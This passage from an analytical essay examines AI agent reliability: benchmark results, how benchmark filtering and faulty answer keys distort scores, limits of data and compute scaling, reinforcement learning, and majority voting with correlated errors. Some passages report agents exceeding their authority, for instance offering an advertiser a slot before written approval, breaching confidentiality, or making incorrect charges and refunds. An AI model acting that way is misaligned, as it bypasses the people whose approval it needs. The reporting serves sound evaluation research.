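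Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, a website that accompanies the study, reports that calibration improved noticeably, but discrimination didn't improve consistently and in some cases got worse. Most models handled technical faults and changed formats well, but some still did worse when a request was only reworded. The newest models broke rules less often, and their most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds. All the models had a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k, so they often failed tasks they were able to solve.

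The overall score is a rather poor guide to whether an agent gets things right every time, because outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of it. If outcome consistency rose from 0.5 to 0.9 and nothing else changed, the overall score would rise by only 0.04. Another two-ninths comes from the scores for faults and changed formats, which had little room to improve. An agent also loses points for reaching the right answer by a different route each time, which matters to an auditor but which a customer may never notice. The persistent gap between pass@k and pass^k is therefore better evidence of unreliability than the nearly flat trend in the overall score.

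Even a flat score for outcome consistency can conceal progress. Writing C for its average over all tasks, and expanding the square, gives:

pass^2 = pass@1 − (1 − C)/4

If C stays at 0.6 while an agent's accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, its chance of getting a task right twice in a row rises from 40% to 70%. The agent is then far more dependable for its users, although it is no more consistent as measured by C.

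The same point applies to comparisons of large and small models. Princeton University reports that smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggests that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. That may be right, but new abilities could also produce this pattern. Suppose a small model always solves three of ten tasks and always fails the other seven, while a larger model always solves six and solves the other four half the time. The small model has perfect consistency and the larger one scores 0.6, though the larger one reliably solves twice as many tasks. When a model begins to solve a task that it used to fail every time, its consistency drops, and it recovers only once the model solves that task nearly every time.

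Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but this is only partly true. At 50% accuracy C can be anywhere from 0 to 1, but at 95% it can't be below 0.81. Predictability also depends on accuracy. An agent that gives its own average success rate as its confidence on every task scores 0.76 if that rate is 60% and 0.91 if it is 90%, even though it is no better at recognising which tasks it will fail. Rising accuracy alone should have lifted this part of the score, which makes the small overall gain harder to dismiss.

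### Easy questions, many times over

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark that appeared in November, tested 18 models on much easier tasks, using 544 elementary prompts. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs, and the model must count those in the foreground with no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

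The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. Under the main measure, family pass^4, a model gets credit for a family only if all 16 of its answers are right, four for each prompt (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The models had no web search and couldn't run code.

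The top five models got between 96% and 98% of single attempts right and solved every family at least once, but they averaged 85.8% on the all-correct measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on the all-correct measure. On the latter, Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

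Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly and got all 16 answers right in 92.4% of families. If its errors had been independent, it would have got all 16 right in only 70% of families (0.978^16). If they had all fallen in families that it failed completely, the figure would have been 97.8%. Its errors were therefore clustered, but not confined to families that it failed completely. It gave at least one wrong answer in 7.6% of families, or about ten of them. Since 2.2% of all its answers were wrong, about 29% of its answers in those families were wrong.

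Kelly and colleagues single out 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each solved between 98.5% and 100% of families at least once, but the share solved every time ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. Models with almost identical capability on these questions therefore differed greatly in reliability, which is good evidence that the two need separate measurements. The results are also more encouraging than the Princeton trend, because one model solved 92.4% of families every time, so low reliability isn't common to all current models.

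People also made mistakes on these questions. Four human raters attempted each original question, and DeepMind kept it only if at least three got it right. Their average accuracy was 90.8%, below that of the top five models on single attempts. If errors were independent, a person with that accuracy would get all 16 answers right about 21% of the time. Human errors probably cluster too, which would make the true figure higher.

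Astra's score is based on only 136 families, so its margin of error is about plus or minus 4.5 percentage points. That is small enough to distinguish its score from Gemini 4 Carbon's, but far too large to distinguish 99% from 99.9%.

Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. In *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, Rojas (2026) attributes 31% of all errors to misjudging a position, direction or path in an image and 23% to miscounting objects. Pictures accompany 316 of the prompts (58%), so the error rate on those prompts was at least about twice the rate on text-only prompts.

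Extra reasoning helped much more with text and symbolic tasks than with vision. This is probably because a model can find an arithmetic mistake by rechecking its work, but if it has misread a picture, it will reason carefully from the wrong facts. More test-time compute can therefore leave a large class of errors almost unchanged. This matters less for a company that processes typed orders than for one that wants a robot to count boxes.

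### A day at work

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a different kind of difficulty. Each agent spends a simulated day in one of 60 occupations, with email, chat and a calendar, while language models play its colleagues. The work is technically easy, but the agent has to know whose approval it needs and what it may tell whom. The 100 tasks contain 566 checks, and a run succeeds only if it passes every check in its task.

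In one task, the agent is a television programming director whose schedule change displaces an advertiser's show. The agent must not offer the advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager agrees in writing. GPT-6.2 Astra did everything right in one run and offered the slot too early in the other two. In one of those two, it tried to take the offer back, but the advertiser had already received it.

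Barres and colleagues tested eleven models, most of them at two levels of reasoning effort, and ran every task three times. Astra at its highest effort was the best:

| | Measured | If every run had an independent 68.2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| pass@3 | 84.0% | 96.8% |
| pass^3 | 50.0% | 31.7% |

Astra passed half the tasks in all three runs, failed 16% in all three, and passed the remaining 34% in only some runs. Its success rate on those inconsistent tasks was a little over 50%. If Astra could repeat its successes every time, it would score 84% without learning to do anything new. But three runs is a small sample, and Astra would probably fail a fourth attempt at some of the tasks it passed three times.

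Averaged over the models, agents passed 92.8% of the checks that were technically difficult and 69.7% of those where the difficulty came from other people. They did worst on checks of discretion and fairness, passing 61.3%. Fifty-four professionals worked through the same days, and the average agent did better than they did on everything except discretion, where it did no better. So an employer who replaced a person with an agent wouldn't necessarily get more mistakes, although no one has yet compared how often people and agents pass the same day three times in a row.

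### How faults in a benchmark distort reliability

Both of these 2026 benchmarks contain only tasks that some model had failed. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. For CoworkerBench, coding agents generated 3,354 tasks, and researchers accepted 100 that at least one of four models had failed. Choosing tasks this way helps separate good models from better ones, but the scores don't estimate how often a model fails at easy questions or office work in general.

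To see how much this can matter, suppose that only one easy question in 50 would have passed DeepMind's filter, and that Astra almost never fails the other 49. Its 2.2% error rate on the benchmark would correspond to about 0.04% on all easy questions, which is better than three nines (99.9% accuracy). The one-in-50 figure is invented, and the real share could be much higher or lower.

The filter also favours questions that models answer inconsistently. A model with a 1% chance of failing a question will fail at least once in four attempts 4% of the time, but with a 30% chance this rises to 76%. The filter therefore removes nearly all the questions that models answer dependably. It also biases comparisons over time against the models used for filtering. Some of their failures were due to chance, so a newer model of the same quality would do better on the selected questions.

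Wrong answer keys cause a different problem, because an agent that is always right will fail the affected tasks every time and look perfectly consistent but incapable. Its predictability score also falls, since the benchmark counts its confident, correct answers as overconfident mistakes. When the Princeton researchers removed grading errors from τ-bench's airline tasks, safety and predictability scores improved for almost every model. A developer who didn't know about the errors might have tried to train away justified confidence.

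Wrong answer keys matter more when a model must answer every prompt in a family correctly to pass. If 2% of the prompts in Humanity's First Exam had wrong keys, distributed at random, 7.8% of families would contain at least one and be impossible to pass, which is slightly more than Astra's entire shortfall. The agreement of at least three human raters makes such a high rate unlikely for the original questions, but the example shows that a test must have very few wrong keys for a score above 90% to mean much.

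Errors that vary from run to run are worse for measures of consistency. If a judge wrongly failed 2% of checks at random, an agent that never made a mistake would score 89% on pass@1 and 71% on pass^3 on a benchmark with as many checks per task as CoworkerBench. The judge's errors would make the agent seem inconsistent. Colleagues played by language models add more variation, since they can reply differently each time. Real colleagues do that too, so an agent ought to cope with it, but pass^3 on such a task doesn't measure only the agent's own randomness.

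Barres and colleagues took unusual care over these problems. They used a task only if an exemplary workday passed every check and about seven deliberately flawed ones failed the checks written for them. Software discarded any run in which the planned events didn't happen and confirmed that the judge's quotations appeared in the record. Of 6,000 runs, only 53 never received a grade. When the researchers asked five models to grade runs without the written checks, four missed more than half of the failures.

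### Is scale responsible?

A newer model usually differs from the last one in its training data, reinforcement learning and development methods, as well as its size, so scale may not explain why it is or isn't more reliable. This makes it hard to tell from the Princeton trend how much scale affects reliability. The Princeton study concludes that scaling alone won't solve the reliability problem and that developers need to work on reliability directly. It cites the gains in calibration and safety as evidence that deliberate effort works. But it also reports that calibration, robustness and safety generally improve with model size, so scaling could have produced some of those gains.

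Comparing different sizes within one family of models removes some of these differences. In the word-adding experiment by Sinha and colleagues, larger models in the same family stayed accurate for many more turns, even though nearly all the models could do a single step. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used Alibaba's Qwen3 family to study whether the failures that remain become more random as models grow. The question comes from AI safety, where it matters whether a powerful system would fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically.

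They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error has a consistent part, called bias, and a random part, called variance. On a multiple-choice question, a model that picks the same wrong option every time has only bias, while one that switches between options also has variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". They estimated it from at least 30 answers to most questions.

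As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, they made fewer errors at every level of difficulty and improved fastest on the hardest questions. A smaller share of their errors was random on easy questions, but on the hardest ones that share stayed the same or increased, though this trend was noisy.

A model's random error can fall even as it becomes a larger share of the total. If a small model has an error of 0.40 and half of it comes from variance, the random part is 0.20. If a larger model has an error of 0.10 and 70% of it comes from variance, the random part is 0.07. The larger model is more incoherent by this definition, but its random error is almost two-thirds lower. Hägele and colleagues conclude that scale alone seems unlikely to eliminate incoherence, which is a weaker claim than that scale makes models less reliable.

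The result for easy questions may matter more for uses that need several nines of reliability, because those uses mostly involve tasks the model can already do. If the remaining errors on easy questions are less random, the model is more likely to repeat a wrong answer, and running it again won't reveal the mistake. Astra's behaviour on Humanity's First Exam was less extreme, since most of its answers were right even in the families it missed.

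Longer reasoning went with more randomness in all three frontier models that Hägele and colleagues tested (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini). Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Answers that took longer than usual were more inconsistent, although about equally accurate on average. But when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, the random share of the error fell slightly, so the comparison doesn't show that allowing more reasoning causes the inconsistency. A model may instead reason for longer when its reasoning has already gone wrong.

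Changing the reasoning effort of a single model is the cleanest available test of scaling in the broad sense, because everything else about the model stays the same. In CoworkerBench, higher effort reduced failures by 30% on checks that required the agent to do something, such as inform the newsroom, but by only 10% on checks that required it to refrain from something, such as promising an advertiser a slot. Reducing failures tenfold would take six or seven successive cuts of 30% for the first kind of check, and about 22 cuts of 10% for the second.

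General capability was also a poor guide to whether models kept information confidential. Barres and colleagues compared their results with a broad capability index from the research group Epoch AI. The correlation was 0.30 for checks on confidentiality and 0.87 for all other checks. They suggest that confidentiality may not improve with general capability. Eleven models are too few to settle that, since a measured correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8.

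## Can data and compute grow enough, or be used better?

If each additional nine of reliability takes hundreds or thousands of times the resources, the supply of those resources matters as much as the scaling exponent. Text and chips both limit how far developers can scale a language model, and on current trends text looks like the tighter limit.

### How much text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimate that public text written by people amounts to about 300 trillion usable tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure excludes text too poor to train on and includes the gain from reusing text. They expected developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than is optimal, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. If they used five times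 the optimal amount, they would reach the limit by 2027.

The estimate has changed a lot since 2022, when the same group counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected developers to exhaust it by 2024. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can train models better than curated collections, and that models can train on the same text repeatedly without much loss. So the stock of usable text depends partly on technique, and it could grow again. The estimate also excludes pictures and video, as well as private messages, which raise legal problems.

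Microsoft trained MAI-Base-2 on 50 trillion tokens, counting repeats. A supply of 300 trillion tokens is six times that, and 1,000 trillion is twenty times. Developers could also keep enlarging their models after the text stops growing. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this would bring the same gains as up to 100 times more compute before levelling off. Under the rule that model size and text should grow together, 100 times the compute goes with ten times the text, so larger models could replace another tenfold increase in text.

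With no irreducible error, multiplying the data by a factor g adds β × log₁₀(g) nines:

| Growth in text | β = 0.35 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 0.27 nines | 0.08 nines |
| 20 times | 0.46 nines | 0.13 nines |
| 60 times (6 times, plus much larger models) | 0.62 nines | 0.18 nines |
| 200 times (20 times, plus much larger models) | 0.81 nines | 0.23 nines |

In this table, a system that starts at 90% accuracy would end at 98.4% in the best case and 91.6% in the worst, so no row reaches 99%. The pessimist's claim about finite data therefore holds up fairly well at these exponents for a general language model with an unchanged recipe. At β = 0.5, the last row would give 1.15 nines.

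The main weakness of the calculation is that it treats all text as equally useful for the task. A company that wants its model to read invoices correctly has little use for another trillion tokens of web pages, but it can pay people to label invoices, and the stock of public text doesn't limit that kind of data.

### How fast compute can grow

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. The largest run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026 was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that there is enough text for an optimally balanced run of 5 × 10^28 operations, 100 times larger. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, developers would reach that size in under three years.

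The chips for much of that increase already exist. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at peak. If the site ran at 40% of its peak for nine months, it would perform about 1.4 × 10^28 operations, nearly 30 times as many as Grok 4 took.

Fivefold growth will be hard to keep up after that. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply only while the leading companies take a larger share of the chips or train for longer. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, but Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months by 2027, beyond which they stop making economic sense. The leading companies can still increase their share of the chips.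 Once they no longer can, Epoch AI argues, their growth will depend on total chip production, in an industry whose capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

With the illustrative compute exponent of 0.3 from earlier, adding a nine of reliability requires about 2,200 times the compute. That much growth would take nearly five years at the current pace and more than eight years at 2.5-fold a year.

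### A lower constant or a higher exponent

A better method can lower the constant a in the power law or raise the exponent β. The table compares an original method at β = 0.2 with two improvements. One needs a tenth of the data for any given accuracy, and the other starts from the same point but has β = 0.25. Each entry gives the data needed as a multiple of what the original method needs for 90% accuracy.

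| Accuracy | Original method | A tenth of the data | Higher exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 99% | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 10 billion | 1 billion | 100 million |
| 99.99% | 10^15 | 10^14 | 10^12 |

A tenfold saving is worth a great deal of money, but the next nine still takes 100,000 times the data. If the developer uses the saving to improve accuracy, they gain a fifth of a nine, and only once. With the higher exponent, every nine takes 10,000 times the data instead of 100,000, so the advantage grows with each nine.

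The two improvements need exactly the same amount of data at 99% accuracy, so a researcher would have to test them at several sizes to find out which one delivers the expected saving. Most reports of a more efficient method give the saving at one size or over a narrow range of sizes.

### Choosing better examples

Data selection has the strongest theoretical case for making error fall faster as data grows, rather than only reducing it by a constant factor. Suppose a model has to learn the temperature at which a material melts, and each example is a random temperature labeled "solid" or "liquid". After n examples, the range that could contain the melting point is roughly proportional to 1/n, because most new temperatures are too far from the melting point to narrow it. If the developer instead always tests the middle of the remaining range, each example halves it. Narrowing the range tenfold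 then takes three or four more examples instead of ten times as many.

*Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) analyses data pruning for a simple neural network. In theory, the error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept, as long as the developer has a good measure of difficulty and discards a larger share of the examples as the collection grows. It is best to keep the hard examples when data is plentiful, but the easy ones are more useful when data is scarce, because the network hasn't yet learned the basics.

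Their experiments only partly supported the theory. Image classifiers improved faster than a power law on several datasets, including ImageNet. But most of the ten difficulty measures tested on ImageNet worked poorly, and the best ones required a lot of computation and a label for every picture. Pruning also tended to increase the imbalance between classes, which is a drawback for a method meant to reduce errors on rare cases.

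The melting point example also shows a deeper limit to selection. If the temperatures have to come from an existing collection, locating the melting point to one part in 1,000 takes only about ten labels, but the collection must contain about 1,000 temperatures, or none will be close enough. One part in 10,000 takes about 13 labels and a collection of about 10,000. So selection can greatly reduce the labelling and training needed, but the collection still has to grow as a power law. For a language model already trained on most of the public web, a larger collection is hard to find.

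Tests at larger scale have mostly shown constant-factor savings in compute. *DataComp-LM*, a 2024 project on filtering web text, trained a 7-billion-parameter model that performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B across 53 tasks with 6.6 times less compute. At a compute exponent of 0.3, that saving adds a quarter of a nine. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), Goyal, Maini and colleagues found that the best filter depends on the compute available. A strict filter works better in a short run, but a long run repeats the small selection so often that a looser filter overtakes it. This is nearly the opposite of the theory's prediction that harsher pruning helps more as training grows.

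### Repeating and generating text

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as the same amount of new text. After that, each pass was worth less. The paper's fitted curve implies that even endless repetition is worth at most about 16 times the original text. The 300 trillion tokens already include a factor of two to five for repetition, so the table above already includes much of this gain.

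Repeating the text also can't add cases that it doesn't contain. Hutter's memorising learner gains nothing from a second pass, because it stored everything in the first. A real network does gain from repetition, since it takes several exposures to learn most things, but no number of passes will teach it a birthday that isn't in the text.

Synthetic text, which a model writes for other models to train on, is unlimited, but it can lose rare cases. Suppose one kind of case makes up a millionth of the real data, and a model that reproduces the data perfectly writes a million examples. The chance that none of them contains the case is about 37%. If the next model trains only on those examples, it can't learn the case, and neither can any later model trained only on its output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues demonstrated this kind of decline in *Nature* in 2024 and called it model collapse.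 The rare content that determines a model's last remaining errors disappeared first.

Collapse depends on discarding the real data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues kept the original data and added each round of synthetic data to it, and the models stayed stable. Developers would normally keep the original data anyway, so collapse is a weaker objection to synthetic data than it first seemed. But avoiding collapse doesn't make a model reliable. A model that gets a fact wrong will repeat the error in the training text it generates, and somebody has to catch it. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) argues that nobody can verify the quality of synthetic text on open-ended subjects, and that it is less varied than human writing. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in narrow areas such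 as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and discard the bad ones.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning goes further by training the model on its own graded attempts. Developers don't have to supply solutions, only problems and a way to check the model's answers.

The most thorough public measurements come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They trained mainly an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on another 1,000, with 16 attempts at each. Their curve for the pass rate R at compute C is:

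R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets the steepness. A curve fitted to the first half of a run closely predicted the second half, including in a run of 100,000 hours.

The exponent in this curve is far better than any in pre-training. Well beyond C_mid, the distance to the ceiling shrinks in proportion to C^(−B), and B was about 2 for the paper's best recipe, so cutting that distance tenfold takes only about three times the compute. But the ceiling was 61%, which leaves an error floor of 39%. Three times the compute might take the model from 55% to 60.4%, and no amount of further training on the same problems would take it past 61%.

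Most of the changes to the training method that Khatri and colleagues tried made learning faster or slower without moving the ceiling much, but a few raised it. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing outputs of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 also raised it, as did using a larger model. The larger model passed the smaller one's final score with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Longer outputs and larger models count as scaling in the broad sense, so these results are evidence in its favour. But two models are too few to show how quickly the ceiling rises with size, which determines how much scaling several nines of reliability would take.

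Company charts often show a straight line instead, like the log-linear gains that Amodei describes. Meta reported one for its Muse Spark model in April 2026. Such a line doesn't show when gains will level off, or at what score. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that it is weak evidence against a ceiling because, over the range of compute used for fitting, a straight line and an S-curve were often almost indistinguishable. The researchers then trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for nearly twice as long. The version trained on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the version that also practised programming levelled off, as the S-curve had predicted.

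Cheng and colleagues also found that after reinforcement learning, their models did better on a single attempt but solved fewer of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. This happened on most of the tests, especially in mathematics. Training on mathematics reduced the average number of different strategies in 16 answers to a question from 3.24 to 2.66. The models became more consistent at problems they could already solve sometimes, but lost some of their rare successes. For a user who needs the same right answer every time, the gain outweighs the loss. The pattern did not hold on a planning puzzle called BoxNet, which the Qwen3 model rarely solved at first. Its success rate there rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% in 1,024 attempts.

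Gains outside the training subject were much less predictable. After Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 were trained on the same mathematics problems, one improved and the other got worse on many other tasks. Developers therefore can't count on training with problems a program can check to make a model more reliable at tasks no program can check, such as choosing what to tell an advertiser.

Ord raised a different objection in a 2025 essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, arguing that developers could afford huge increases in reinforcement learning only because they had started from a very small amount. In the charts OpenAI published for its first reasoning model, o1, a hundredfold increase raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 33% to 66%. According to Khatri and colleagues, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 3.75% as much compute as pre-training, so ten times as much would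 have raised the total by about a third. When the two stages use equal compute, ten times as much reinforcement learning makes the total 5.5 times as large. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted for this reason that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027.

### Longer reasoning

The same o1 charts showed better returns from letting the model reason longer. By Ord's reading, a hundredfold increase in reasoning raised the contest score from about 20% to 80%.

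If both curves are logistic and can reach 100%, we can estimate how much compute each extra nine would take. On a logistic curve, the odds (right answers divided by wrong ones) rise as a power of compute. Going from 20% to 80% raises the odds sixteenfold, from 0.25 to 4, and takes 100 times the reasoning compute. Going from 90% to 99% raises the odds elevenfold, which would take about 54 times the reasoning compute, and each later nine would take about 46 times. With reinforcement learning, each nine would take between 2,000 and 3,200 times the compute. These figures are extrapolated from one contest, well past the end of the charts, so only the large difference between the two methods is very informative.

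Training is a single expense, but the customer pays for reasoning on every answer. An answer that costs one cent at 99% accuracy would cost 46 cents at 99.9% and about $21 at 99.99%, which is more than the $5 the automated reply in the opening example saved the business. According to Epoch AI's figures, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips grows 49% each year. At that rate, cheaper hardware would take nearly ten years to offset a 46-fold increase in cost.

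Some errors hardly decrease however much a model reasons, such as the misread pictures in Humanity's First Exam and the failures of restraint in CoworkerBench. On broader measures, the change to reasoning models had a large effect. Epoch AI found a one-off jump in performance and then a trend two to three times as fast on three of four metrics, with no acceleration on the fourth. Companies introduced longer reasoning and heavier reinforcement learning within the same few months, so these trends don't show how much each contributed.

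### How much of recent progress comes from better methods

Training methods also changed during all the trends described so far. In 2024 Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. With training compute growing fivefold annually, this gain in efficiency makes up roughly 40% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

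The share is probably higher now. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data and staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. So at Anthropic, at least, the slowdown predicted early in the year had not arrived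 by October.

The finding is less certain than the headline suggests. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the acceleration but concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by the old pace, and that only the unreleased models rule this out. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%.

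If the doubling is real, methods must have sped up by more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats capability as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Suppose compute and methods each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total doubles to four units and compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three. They are then improving three times as fast as before and supply three-quarters of the progress. Cotra estimates that methods are improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which corresponds to a share of 75% to 83%.

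Under the same assumption, with a compute exponent of 0.3, growth in training compute alone would add a nine of reliability roughly every 4.8 years. If methods contribute as much as compute, it would take 2.4 years, and if the rate of total progress then doubles, 1.2 years. Each method improvement may only lower the constant, so that a nine still takes about 2,200 times the effective compute. But regular improvements have the same effect as a growing supply of chips while they continue. Cotra expects each one to take more work than the last, because researchers find the easy ones first.

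These periods assume that gains on a benchmark index also reduce the last few errors on a task, which METR didn't test. Its measure covers problems with clear answers, and a model can score higher on such an index by solving harder problems while still sometimes failing easy ones. The small reliability gains in the Princeton study are a reason for caution.

Developing better methods also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to give its faster researchers more computing power for experiments. In one model he uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Quadrupling labour alone then gives 2.1 times the progress, while quadrupling research compute as well gives four times. After allowing for growth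 in research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. This doesn't contradict METR's statement about compute, which concerned the growth of training compute.

Companies are still buying progress with compute when they use it to run experiments in search of better methods, and this makes their prospects better than the table of nines suggests. But it isn't scaling alone in either sense, because the experiments are useful only when they turn up a method the company didn't have before. If better methods now supply half or more of the progress, we can't tell from rising benchmark scores what the old recipe would have achieved with more data and chips. The amount of data and compute needed to add a nine under a fixed recipe also doesn't predict how companies will do if they change the recipe several times a year.

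## Can repetition and checking make up for an unreliable model?

Besides improving training, developers can try to reduce a model's mistakes by repeating work and comparing the results, or by checking each result before anyone uses it. Engineers have long used these methods to build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that computer memory and digital communication lose and flip bits all the time, but error correction hides this from users. Whether these methods work for a language model depends on whether its mistakes are random or it keeps making the same ones.

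### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose a model gives the right answer 90% of the time, and a developer asks it three times, then takes the majority answer. If the errors are independent, all three answers are right 72.9% of the time (0.9³) and exactly two are right 24.3% of the time (3 × 0.9² × 0.1), so the majority is right 97.2% of the time. Five votes raise this to 99.1% and nine to 99.9%. Nine votes take nine times the computation per answer and cut the error rate from 10% to about 0.1%. At the illustrative exponent of 0.3 used earlier, achieving the same reduction through training would take about 4.6 million times the training compute.

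But voting only makes the model's most common answer more likely to win. If a model is right 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a majority vote of nine independent attempts is right only 27% of the time. If it gets a question wrong every time, no number of votes will help. The table compares two models that are both 90% accurate on a single attempt. One makes independent errors, while the other always fails the same 5% of questions and makes independent errors on the rest.

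| Votes | Independent errors | 5% of questions always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 94.9% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 95.0% |

Real questions aren't split so neatly. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, give each voter a hidden score for every case, partly shared with the other voters and partly its own. The voter errs when the score passes a cutoff. If p is the accuracy of one voter and ρ the correlation between two voters' scores, the error rate of an infinitely large majority vote is:

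error floor = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. When p is 90% and ρ is 0.6, the error floor is 4.9%, so even unlimited votes remove only about half of the errors. Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% requires ρ to be below about 0.3.

### How often models make the same mistake

Li and Hai estimated ρ from 174,384 yes-or-no judgements by 28 models, on tasks such as deciding whether a program was correct. ρ averaged about 0.6 between open models from different families. The median ρ between repeated samples from one model was 1.00, so the samples were near-copies and a vote of three gained almost nothing.

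Voting has worked much better on open-ended problems. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a well-known early result in which self-consistency, a method that votes over several chains of reasoning, raised accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. Wrong answers to such problems can differ widely from one another, while right answers agree. The gain shrinks as single-attempt accuracy improves, because fewer errors are left to fix.

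Reasoning also makes the remaining errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models and collected eight answers to each question. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 32-billion-parameter model on one mathematics test, the chance of a match rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Voting over eight answers took eight times the computation and removed about a quarter of the errors on that test, whether or not the models reasoned. This is about an eighth of a nine, where one nine is a tenfold reduction in errors. Weighting the votes by signs of the model's confidence did not reliably beat a plain majority in any of 280 combinations of method, model and test.

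Asking different models seems an obvious remedy, but their errors overlap too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether they contradict each other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of independent votes:

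effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1) × correlation)

For nine judges this gives 2.2, and adding more similar judges can't raise it above 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single judge on 71.8%, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. The answers counted as right were the majority opinions of 100 people who sometimes disagreed a lot, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar result on multiple-choice questions, where a vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%. When models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

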